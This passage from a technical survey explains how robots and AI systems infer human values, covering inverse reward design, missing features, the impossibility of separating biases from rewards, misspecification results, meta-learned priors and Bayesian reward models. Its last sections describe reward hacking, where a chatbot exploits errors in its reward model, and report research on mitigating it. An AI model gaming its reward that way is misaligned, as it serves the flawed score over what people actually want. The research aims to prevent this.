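In the 2020 paper, the robot also learned from whole demonstrations. It knew three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It computed a joint posterior over 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to the table with different aims:

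| Aim | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| keep away from the laptop | yes | the right weights and a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| keep away from the person | no | no clear favourite and a low β |
| keep away from the person, from another starting point | no | "avoid the laptop" with a high β from some demonstrations, and a low β from others |
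| keep close to the table | yes | an unclear answer from one demonstration, and the right weights from all 12 together |

The third row shows how the method can fail. From the new starting point, some people's paths avoided both their own bodies and the laptop. The robot's laptop feature explained these paths well, so they did not reveal that another feature was missing. Other people took a shorter path past the laptop, which "avoid the laptop" could not explain. Across all 12 demonstrations, β was lower than when people really were avoiding the laptop, but laptop avoidance was still slightly favored as the explanation.

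In the fourth row, the robot had the right feature but predicted poorly how people would act on it. Its ideal path dropped straight to the table, whereas most people lowered the cup gradually. A low β can therefore also come from an error in the choice model, and Bobu and colleagues say their method can't distinguish this from a missing feature.

They suggest several responses to a low β. A robot working with someone on a shared task could stop and ask what the person meant. A robot working alone could ignore the correction and carry on.

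### Lava that no designer mentioned

A robot may also represent a feature that would matter to its owner but have no evidence about how she values it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt, grass and targets. Her reward function doesn't penalise lava because she never thought of it, so the robot drives through lava when it later encounters some.

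Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants. Their choice model assumes that designers tend to pick reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · V(w̃, w, M))

Here w̃ is the reward function Alice wrote, w is a candidate for what she really wants, and M is the map she tested on. V is the average reward, according to w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces on M. The formula uses ∝, "is proportional to", because the probabilities of all the reward functions she could have written must be scaled to add up to one.

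Suppose the candidates differ only in the reward for lava, which is −10, 0 or +10 with equal prior probability. No path on the test map crosses lava, so Alice's reward function has the same likelihood under all three, and the posterior equals the prior. If the robot planned with the average reward, as Ramachandran and Amir recommend, it would assign lava a reward of zero and might still drive through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample reward functions from the posterior and choose the path that does best in the worst case, using the lowest sampled reward at each step.

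A robot that plans for the worst case needs a reference point for reward, because only differences between rewards have meaning. If the features happened to be scaled so that one action always scored zero, the robot would choose that action unless an alternative was better under every sampled reward function. The method that worked best in their tests set the average features of the behaviour on the training map to zero, so the robot prefers paths similar to those it would have taken on that map.

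In simulations of inverse reward design, lava covered 5% of the test map. Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward function literally. This held even when the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw sensor readings whose typical values differed between kinds of terrain. The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it sometimes labelled lava as a target, which left the robot's planner with no uncertainty about those squares.

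The same method helped with features that always occurred together in training. In one test, two sensors gave matching readings for every square on the training map, so the map could not show which sensor mattered. Their readings differed for lava, which was not on that map. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Their method relies on a hypothesis space that contains something close to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what Alice wants, so being uncertain about the weights would not help.

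### Which gaps are worth a question?

Instead of avoiding everything unfamiliar, a system can ask about it. Soares (2015) discusses this in *The Value Learning Problem* for a system that learns from outcomes labelled good or bad. He retells a parable about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden in a forest. All the pictures with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and all those without on a sunny day, so the classifier had learned to measure brightness. It did very well on held-out pictures from the same two days and badly on new ones.

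Soares worries about the same mistake with human values. A learner trained on happy people with good labels and suffering people with bad ones might label anything human-shaped that looks happy as good, including mechanical dolls. Nobody would think to include such dolls with a bad label, because it seems too obvious that they don't count. A safe learner would therefore need to find the dimensions on which its data provide no information and ask its operators about them.

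Finding such dimensions is easy, but most of them don't matter. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether the human-shaped things need brains, the programmers have stopped paying attention. To choose good questions, the learner already needs some idea of what people are likely to care about. Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from very few examples. Taylor (2016) lists detecting such underdetermined cases as a machine learning research problem called "inductive ambiguity identification".

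A robot can at least look for gaps among the features it already has. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that infers which features its demonstrations covered too thinly. People may neglect a feature because it is hard to demonstrate or because it never mattered in the training situations. The robot says which features it is unsure about and asks for a demonstration that addresses them. In a simulated tabletop task and in a study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the reward function significantly better with these requests than with random ones. It has few possible questions to consider because somebody has already chosen the features.

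### Teaching a missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) extends the earlier work on pushes by letting people teach the robot features it lacks. When a low β suggests that the robot can't explain a correction, it asks the person for "feature traces". To teach it to avoid a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance is comfortable, then does the same in other directions.

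A small neural network learns the feature from these traces. It maps the raw state, such as the positions of the joints and objects, to a number between 0 and 1. The feature should fall steadily along each trace, so the network learns from every pair of states on a trace, using the Bradley-Terry model. Further pairs train it to give all traces about the same starting value and about the same ending value. Ten traces of 20 states each give 10 × 190 = 1,900 pairs of the first kind and 90 of the second. The robot then adds the new feature with a weight of zero and uses the correction it couldn't explain to update the weight.

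Bobu and colleagues compared this method with asking for full demonstrations and learning a neural reward function from the raw state. Feature traces required less human input and produced rewards that generalised better. The person giving a feature trace deliberately varies the missing feature, which a demonstration of the whole task shows only indirectly. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a 2022 paper on the same method, also has people teach every feature separately before they demonstrate the whole task.

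Accidental correlations remain a problem even with such targeted data. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train the network on positions and orientations together, because the two were correlated in the traces. They therefore gave it only one or the other, depending on the feature, so the designer still had to know roughly what kind of feature the person was teaching. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) reduces the ambiguity by having the person move an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the object can explain the difference.

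Feature traces also require the person to know what is wrong and to be able to show it by moving the robot's arm. If the person dislikes the smell of a room and the robot has no sensor for smell, a trace cannot teach the robot that preference.

### One per cent of the prior

A designer can avoid some of these failures by starting with a wider hypothesis space. Suppose the robot's designer thinks the owner almost certainly cares about a single feature, but allows for rules about whether two features agree. Ten features form 45 pairs, and the owner might like a match or a mismatch in each pair, which gives 90 agreement rules, including "exactly one of window open and heating on". The designer equally divides 0.99 of the prior among the 20 single-feature rules and 0.01 among the 90 agreement rules.

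We can measure the cost of this with the refined bound on the number of error-free examples, which uses ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln N. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) calls it the non-uniform PAC bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") and points out that it turns into the ordinary bound when the prior is uniform. For an error below 10% with 95% confidence, the figures are:

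| Prior | Owner cares about one feature | Owner cares about a match or mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| only the 20 single-feature rules | 60 | no number is enough |
| 0.99 on single-feature rules, 0.01 on agreement rules | 61 | about 121 |
| uniform over all 110 rules | 77 | 77 |

If the designer's expectation is right, allowing for 90 other rules means the robot needs at most one more example (the exact bound rises from 59.9 to 60.0). If the expectation is wrong, the robot needs about twice as many examples but can still learn the owner's taste. Even if the designer gave the agreement rules a combined prior of one in a million, about 213 examples would be enough.

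As before, the bound is pessimistic. When all rooms are equally common, each incorrect rule has at most an even chance of fitting each new mark. After 18 marks, the true agreement rule has about 29 times the average combined weight of its rivals, although its prior was about one in 9,000.

Wilson calls a prior of this kind a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference for some hypotheses that excludes none. He states a version of the bound that also covers learners which get some of their training examples wrong:

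error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

This version of the bound requires more examples for the same precision. To make the last term 0.1, the robot needs about 300 marks if the owner cares about one feature and about 605 if the owner cares about a mismatch. The bound also holds for a learner whose hypothesis space doesn't contain the truth, but the guarantee is then weak. When the owner likes a mismatch, the narrow learner's training error stays near one half, so the upper bound on its error is at least that high.

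Neural networks can also have soft biases of this kind. Wilson describes residual pathway priors, a method that inclines a network towards a symmetry without enforcing it. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its properties, and on molecular data a soft preference for this symmetry worked as well as building it in. When the data had only an approximate symmetry or none, the soft preference did much better than building it in. These experiments did not involve rewards, but they show the same pattern as the table above, where a soft preference loses little performance if the assumption behind it is right and still lets the model recover if it is wrong.

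### A window that stays shut

A wide hypothesis space helps only if the data contain evidence of the unexpected value. Suppose the owner likes exactly one of "window open" and "heating on", but the window stays shut all winter. "The owner likes the heating on" then fits every mark as well as the true rule does, and under the designer's prior it remains 446 times as probable as the true rule. When somebody opens the window in March, the wide learner, like the narrow one, wrongly predicts that the owner still likes the heating on.

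The wide learner can recover by switching to the true rule. If marks are 90% reliable, three correct ones on rooms with an open window are enough for it to switch. The narrow learner can't do this because the true rule is not among the rules it considers.

A wider hypothesis space also makes the method of Bobu and colleagues less reliable, because the method detects errors by a drop in its estimate of β. A learner that can represent every labelling of the rooms will fit any consistent set of marks perfectly, so its estimate never drops. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem with detecting errors in expressive hypothesis spaces. Some hypothesis can usually explain a single demonstration, and only a large and varied dataset makes it unlikely that one wrong hypothesis will fit all the data.

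A neural network faces both difficulties, and it has no explicit prior that the designer could use to predict its behaviour. It can easily represent the owner's real rule, but it may not learn it. Suppose one input is 1 when the window is open and 0 when it is shut, and the window is shut in all the training data from the winter. In gradient training, the change in a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so the weights attached to the window never change. The network's score for a room with an open window then depends on the initial values of those weights. If the designer adds a penalty on large weights, they shrink towards zero instead. The network then ignores the window, and in March it gives a high score to a heated room with the window open.

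## Is a wider hypothesis space enough when people choose imperfectly?

A learner with a wide space of reward functions could recover once somebody opened the window in March. But that learner had a correct model of how the owner's marks depended on the owner's tastes, in which 90% of the marks were right and the errors were random. People's errors are often systematic, so a learner may have to infer both what people value and how they choose.

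Suppose the owner opens a window and leaves the heating on. They may like fresh air in a warm room, or they may hate wasting heat and have forgotten that the heating is on. The robot should turn the heating off only in the second case.

### Four explanations of an open window

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p. The planner maps a reward function to a policy, so it serves as the choice model and contains all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy.

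They make the learner's task as easy as possible by assuming that it already knows π completely, including what the person would do in states that never come up. Even so, every reward function fits, because for any R there is a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. They single out three "degenerate" pairs that fit any behaviour at all. The table adds an ordinary explanation for comparison:

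| Planner | Reward function | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the owner does, 0 for anything else | let the owner carry on exactly as before |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the owner does, 0 for anything else | get the owner to do anything else |
| ignores the reward and follows the owner's policy | 0 for everything | nothing in particular |
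| plans sensibly but forgets the heating | likes fresh air, dislikes wasted heat | turn the heating off |

All four pairs predict the owner's behaviour perfectly. The ambiguity is worse than in the robot's winter data, where more varied rooms would have helped, because here the learner already knows what the owner would do in every room.

A cautious robot can't avoid the problem either. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem about regret, the reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Whatever the robot does, its regret for some reward function will be at least half the worst regret possible. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

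### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The degenerate pairs look contrived, so a prior that favours simple explanations might be expected to reject them. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is known as Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a fitting pair can get the policy by running the planner on the reward function. This takes very little extra code, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
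2. Anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair from it, again with very little extra code.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest pairs that fit.

Suppose the shortest program for the owner's policy is 10,000 bits long, and each conversion takes 50 bits. Then every fitting pair needs at least 9,950 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 10,050.

Every pair of planner and reward function, including the correct one, also has a mirror image that predicts the same behavior. The mirror image reverses the sign of the reward function, and its planner reverses the sign back before planning. This adds at most a few bits to the description, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes an owner who loves fresh air from one who hates it and always acts against their own wishes.

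The proof leaves a gap for the other degenerate pairs. If the sensible explanation of the owner were 20 bits shorter than the next shortest pair, it would be about a million times as probable under a prior that halves with each extra bit. The argument therefore also depends on the sensible explanation being considerably longer than the degenerate ones, which Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture.

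Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The behaviour alone doesn't determine how much of such a payment is error. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals sometimes change their minds about which choice was rational. A sensible explanation therefore contains information that the policy lacks. The argument is plausible, but a compact theory of human planning would count against it.

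Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much, according to an appendix in a longer version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Counting running time as well as program length leaves the planner that ignores rewards as simple as before. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the planner and reward function pair whose reward is always zero. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, but dividing the states into two groups and using a different degenerate pair for each gets around this requirement.

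### What would break the tie

People often agree about what somebody wants and where that person went wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about values and rationality that they did not learn from behaviour alone.

Fairly modest assumptions exclude the degenerate pairs in the table. If rewards can depend only on the state of the house, the owner can't get a reward merely for doing whatever they do, so a perfect planner no longer fits every possible behaviour. If people usually do reasonably well by their own standards, the learner can exclude the planner that seeks the lowest reward and the one that ignores rewards. Knowing what the owner wants in a few situations also helps. For example, if the learner knows that the owner wants to leave on time, and the owner is often late, it can rule out perfect planning and start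 to estimate the owner's errors.

Evidence from inside the decision process may also help. In another appendix to the longer version, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only an unlikely hand can beat hers, but Bob has been playing confidently. She calls. She may be trying to win the money, judging from the cards that Bob's hand is weaker, or trying to flatter Bob by letting him win, judging from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

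If Alice were a computer program, someone could check whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when her chances are good or when they are poor. This works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no labelled variables. Asking Alice would be easier, but Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Her answer is also behaviour, so the learner needs a model of how it relates to what she wants.

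### Ninety-nine boring days

Researchers often choose between models by predictive accuracy. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the better predictor can be worse at inferring values. They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a small error elsewhere in that model may bring its accuracy below 99%.

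The same can happen when models are scored by negative log-likelihood, summed over all the days (lower is better). If the model without a goal gives another boring day a probability of 0.99 each day, its score is 99 × 0.010 + 4.6 = 5.6, where 4.6 is the penalty for the last day. If the model with the goal gives a probability of 0.94 to what the person does on each of the 100 days, its score is 6.2. The model with the goal therefore loses, even though it has the person's values right. If a shortcut to the goal then appeared, the winning model would predict that the person continues the boring task.

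One objection is that the way people work reveals their goals, so a model that captures the goal should also predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable but point to a contrary precedent in language modelling. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet the models that best predicted the next word treated language as a sequence.

Their example of Bob raises a deeper problem. Bob would go on smoking even if a perfect treatment for addiction existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. A model in which he values smoking therefore predicts his choices well across many hypothetical situations, but Steinhardt and Evans still think an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. They mention a proposal to rely on choices people make after long reflection, expert advice or trying out the options. This proposal adds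 a different kind of evidence and assumes that reflection brings choices closer to values.

### Learning the planner with a neural network

Designers can write specific biases into the planner by hand, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did for Naive and Sophisticated planners. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated calculation of Q-values. It takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Because the network is differentiable, gradient training can adjust its weights to match known behaviour, or adjust the reward function while the weights stay fixed.

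Because of the impossibility result, they had to add assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough by itself, since someone who seeks the lowest reward everywhere would also be consistent. They therefore tested two further assumptions, each with its own method:

- The learner knows the person's rewards on some tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks, then uses it to infer the rewards on the others.
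- The person is close to optimal. The learner first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Of the six kinds of agent, one planned perfectly, one discounted the future in the Naive way, one discounted it in the Sophisticated way, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each kind had versions with and without softmax noise, making twelve in total. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the learner with known rewards was given the rewards for 7,000 of them.

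Shah and colleagues scored each method by letting an optimal planner act on the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward it earned. They also tested how often the inferred planner and rewards predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. The method in the last row of the table uses an exact planning calculation instead of the neural network.

| Method | Reward earned, average of all 12 | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Reward earned, softmax demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
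|---|---|---|---|---|
| assume optimal choice | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 61.3% |
| assume softmax choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 59.8% |
| learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 62.0% |
| start near optimal, then learn both | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 63.6% |
| learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| assume optimal choice, exact planner | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% | 25.7% |

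Learning both from scratch gave the best predictions of actions and almost worthless rewards. It is the nearest thing in the experiment to a learner that is free to choose any planner and any reward function, and it failed much as Mindermann and Armstrong's argument would suggest. The exact planner did the opposite for the optimal demonstrator: its predictions were poor, but its rewards were nearly perfect. (Several actions are often equally good on these grids, which limits how accurate any prediction can be.)

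On average, the two methods with added assumptions did better than assuming a fixed choice model with the same neural planner. They helped most when an agent was both biased and noisy. For the noisy Naive agent, learning from known rewards earned 98.5%, compared with 77.3% for assuming softmax choice. But a simple assumption did about as well as learning when it was right, and sometimes even when it was wrong. For example, for the noise-free agent that looked only a few steps ahead, assuming optimal choice earned 82.8%, and the two learning methods earned 81.0% and 82.6%.

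Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate neural planner outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. That holds for the six noise-free agents, where the exact planner beat both learning methods every time, even though it did not account for bias. But the exact planner did worse than both methods for five of the six noisy agents, so an exact planner that assumes the wrong kind of noise can be much worse than an approximate one that adapts. All the agents were simulated. Shah and colleagues expected better neural planners to make learning biases more practical.

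The newer studies of drivers' attention (Banerjee and colleagues) and forgetfulness (Zhu, Katt and Kaski) still rely on assumptions of this kind.

### Harmless errors and harmful ones

No choice model describes people exactly, so it matters which errors a learner can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyzes this for a learner with unlimited data. In their analysis, an error is harmless if the learned reward function always has the same optimal policies as the true one.

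By this standard, a learner that assumes softmax choice tolerates large departures from that assumption. It needs the person to take every action with nonzero probability and to take the best action most often in every state. Suppose an owner takes the best of three actions half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, however bad they are. The softmax learner will misjudge how much worse the other actions are, but it will identify the best one. An owner who forgets the heating on most days does not meet the second condition, because their most frequent action is not their best one.

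Under a stricter standard, the learned reward function must rank all policies correctly, and the only harmless error is a wrong value of β. A learner that assumes people choose optimally tolerates no error, even under the weaker standard.

None of the usual choice models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong predictions of what actions lead to. Suppose the owner airs the bedding every morning, which takes effort c today and brings benefit b tomorrow. If tomorrow counts for γ times as much as today, airing the bedding is worth γb − c. The owner's behaviour reveals at most this total, say 0.5, not b and c separately. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 could settle on b = 1 and c = 0.49, or on b = 150 and c = 148. If the owner's real γ is 0.98, airing is still worth 0.49 under the small numbers, but −1 under the large ones. A robot that has learned the large numbers and later plans with the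 correct γ will stop the airing.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a nearly correct discount rate doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward function, although they had expected it to in their previous paper. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way and 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Any error about the discount rate or about what actions lead to, however small, can leave the learned reward function about 0.5 from the true one. In the bedding example, an error of 0.001 in γ is enough if b is 1,500 and c is 1,484.5.

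Small errors in the observed behaviour can do even more damage. With β = 1, an owner who prefers an open window by 0.01 opens it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers it shut by 0.01 opens it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the observed frequency can therefore reverse the inferred preference. But this owner hardly cares about the window, and the distance measure ignores how strong preferences are, so a large distance doesn't always mean a large loss for the owner.

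These are worst-case results, and prior knowledge can improve on them. Skalse and Abate consider a set of likely reward functions that contains the true one with, for example, 95% probability. If the learner always picks a function from this set, and the choice model tolerates the error within the set, the learned function will be close to the true one with at least 95% probability. In the bedding example, a prior that favours small rewards would make the learner choose the harmless numbers. But the set has to contain the owner's real values, so a designer who narrows it to protect against errors in the choice model risks excluding a value that nobody anticipated.

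A systematic error can even help a learner that models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person is near a dangerous hole, with different rewards in two directions beyond it. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so their behavior doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the learner their preference.

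### A note by the thermostat

Suppose the owner hates wasting heat but leaves the heating on 70% of the time when the window is open. A learner with softmax choice, β = 1 and a fully flexible reward function will estimate that the reward for leaving it on is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher than for turning it off. More data will only narrow the estimate around that wrong value. The usual neural reward model has the same problem, because it combines a very large space of reward functions with a single fixed choice model. A larger network can represent more values, but if the judges make systematic errors, it will still learn those errors as values.

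Now suppose the choice model allows for forgetting. The owner remembers the heating on one day in three, and on those days turns it off 90% of the time. That also leaves the heating on for 70% of days, so the two explanations fit equally well. The robot then puts a note by the thermostat for ten days, and the owner turns the heating off on nine of them. If the owner always remembers when there is a note, the forgetting explanation gives each of those nine days a probability of 0.9, and the other explanation gives 0.3. Over all ten days, the evidence favours forgetting by 3⁹/7, or about 2,800 to one.

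But a sufficiently flexible reward function can fit the new data too. The owner might like the heating on when there is no note and off when there is one, which explains the data from all the days as well as forgetting does. Widening the space of reward functions therefore leaves the two explanations tied again. To break the tie, the learner has to assume that a note affects what the owner remembers and not what the owner wants.

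## Can a prior over rewards be learned from data?

A robot can't learn all the assumptions it needs to interpret its owner's behaviour from that behaviour alone, but it may be able to learn some of them from other people's behaviour. Suppose a company has robots in 100 homes and already knows that 90 of the owners like the heating on and ten like the window shut. A new robot spends the winter in a home where the heating is on exactly when the window is shut, so it can't tell from its data which of the two the owner likes. If it starts with equal priors, it can only guess what to do when somebody later opens the window with the heating still on. If it takes its prior from the 100 homes, it is 90% confident that the owner likes the heating on, so it leaves the window open.

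The group norms in models of moral judgment work in much the same way, but researchers chose in advance the 18 features whose weights vary between people. A neural network can have billions of weights, and nobody knows which distribution over them corresponds to a sensible range of human values. Meta-learning trains a learner on many tasks so that it picks up new ones faster, without anyone having to write that distribution down.

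### Training a starting point

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train the initial weights of a reward network so that a few gradient steps on a new task's demonstrations produce a good reward function. Bourgin and colleagues also gave a network a useful starting point, but theirs came from a psychological theory. Xu and colleagues' method, MandRIL, gets its starting point from demonstrations of other tasks:

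1. The computer picks a batch of training tasks and a few demonstrations of each.
2. For each task, it starts from the shared initial weights and takes one or a few gradient steps on those demonstrations, using maximum entropy IRL as Wulfmeier and colleagues did.
3. It measures how well the adapted network explains other demonstrations of the same task.
4. It changes the initial weights in the direction that would have improved the results of step 3.
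5. The procedure repeats from step 1.

With a single gradient step per task, this amounts to

φ = θ − α · ∂L_train(θ)/∂θ

choose θ to minimise Σ L_test(φ), with the sum over all training tasks

Here θ stands for the initial weights, φ for the weights after adapting to one task, and α for the step size. L is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Step 4 takes a lot of computation because it requires calculating how a change in the initial weights would affect the planned behaviour both before and after adaptation.

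It is simpler to train one network on all the tasks together and then adapt it, but the joint training fits a single reward function to the tasks on average. If half of the earlier owners liked the window open and half liked it shut, the best compromise is to ignore the window, and the network may not learn to detect whether it is open. MandRIL's training favours a network that detects this and can quickly change how much it affects the reward.

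### Why a starting point acts like a prior

Suppose training in other homes has given a reward model a weight of 2 on "heating on", but a weight of 0 best fits the new owner's demonstrations. If each gradient step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, the weight is 2 × 0.9⁵ = 1.18 after five steps and 0.24 after 20. The value after five steps is a weighted average of the starting point (59%) and the best fit (41%). Bayes' rule with a bell-shaped prior centred on 2 also gives a weighted average of these two values, so taking fewer steps has the same effect as using a narrower prior.

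Xu and colleagues cite a proof that this correspondence is exact for linear models with a suitable likelihood, but they call it a coarse approximation for deep networks. Their version also differs from Bayes' rule, under which the data gain influence relative to the prior as they accumulate. Its gradient uses the average of the demonstrations, so extra demonstrations make the best fit more accurate but don't move the weights closer to it in a given number of steps.

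The starting point matters most where the new data contain no evidence. If the window stays shut all winter, the weights attached to "window open" keep their initial values. In MandRIL, those values could be learned from data on homes where people did open windows.

### Five demonstrations in an unfamiliar house

Xu and colleagues first tested MandRIL on SpriteWorld, a set of small maps with objects from the video game StarCraft. Each task has three objects, one goal and two obstacles. The penalty for crossing grass is twice the penalty for crossing dirt. The network receives each map only as an image. It adapts to demonstrations on one map and is then tested on a second map with the same objects in different places.

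After training on 1,000 such tasks, MandRIL did much better with fewer than ten demonstrations than a network trained from scratch on each new task. Training from scratch caught up at about 20 demonstrations. MandRIL also had an advantage when the objects had not appeared in any training task. But the penalties for grass and dirt didn't change between tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how MandRIL would do with somebody who preferred grass.

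The second test took place in simulated houses. The agent had to go to an object or room, or fetch an object and take it somewhere else. The reward network received first-person views in which the software had already labelled the type of object at each point. Xu and colleagues used 1,004 tasks for training and gave each method five demonstrations of every new task. The table shows how often the agent succeeded:

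| Method | Fetch, familiar houses | Go to, familiar houses | Fetch, new houses | Go to, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy the expert's actions | 0.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| train on all tasks together, then adapt | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| train from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| MandRIL before adapting | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |

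MandRIL gained eight to ten percentage points over training from scratch on the fetching tasks and one to three on the easier ones. Training on all tasks together did worse than training from scratch. The last row shows that MandRIL's starting point is itself a poor reward function, but it is useful because a few gradient steps can turn it into a good one.

The method assumes only that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, so its prior contains no hand-written assumptions about values.

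### Uncertainty about the weights

MandRIL produces a single reward function with no measure of its uncertainty. A Bayesian treatment would keep a posterior over the network's weights. The small model from the robot's winter shows why this is useful. It scores a room as a · (heating on) + b · (window shut), and the winter data determine only the sum a + b. Suppose that sum is 1 and the prior on each weight is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The rooms the robot has seen then have scores of 1 and 0, with no uncertainty. A room with the heating on and the window open has a score of a, whose posterior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Gradient training also gave this room a score of 0.5, but didn't show that the score was unreliable.

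The exact posterior cannot be computed for a large network. One approximation is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree, which multiplies the computation needed. Another is the Laplace approximation, which centres a bell curve on the fitted weights and makes it wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes earlier work that applied this only to a small set of weights added to a language model. Reward models of this kind reduced over-optimisation when a system chose the highest-scoring of several answers.

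A bell curve centred on zero expresses no view about what people value. It only makes large weights less likely.

### Factors that can only add

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, give the last layer of a reward model more structure. Their title uses "reward hacking" for what happens when a chatbot exploits errors in its reward model, and RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They calculate the reward of an answer as

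r = Σ f(k) · w(k), with the sum over 1,024 factors k

Here f(k) is how strongly factor k is present in the answer, and w(k) is the factor's weight, which is the same for every answer. Neither can be negative, so a flaw can't subtract from the score, and the network has to represent the flaw's absence as a factor that adds to it.

Both sets of numbers have a prior that peaks at zero, so most factors should be weak or absent in any one answer and many should count for little overall. Duan and colleagues hope that the first kind of sparsity will separate qualities that an ordinary network mixes together, such as helpfulness and length, and that the second will switch off the misleading ones. The language model outputs a probability distribution for each f(k), and training learns another for each w(k). The training objective is

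expected log-likelihood of the preferences − η · (divergence of these distributions from their priors)

Their published algorithm uses a prior with density e^(−x) for each number. In the robot's winter, a and b would then have a joint density of e^(−a) · e^(−b) = e^(−(a + b)), which is the same for every a and b that sum to 1. The new room's score would be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. So the prior rules out scores outside that range, but it doesn't favour heating over the window, or even explanations with only one cause over those with two.

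The explicit prior also has little influence in practice. A standard Bayesian approximation would set η to 1, but Duan and colleagues found that 0.00001 worked best overall. With η ten times smaller than that, accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7%, compared with 72.5% in the main experiment and 64.5% for an ordinary reward model. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the non-negative architecture.

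### Does it prevent reward hacking?

The main comparison used a small Gemma model and 40,000 preference pairs. Besides the gain on RewardBench, accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source rose from 68.8% to 74.2%. Duan and colleagues also report that their model, trained on 1,000 pairs, matched the RewardBench score of an ordinary model trained on 20,000.

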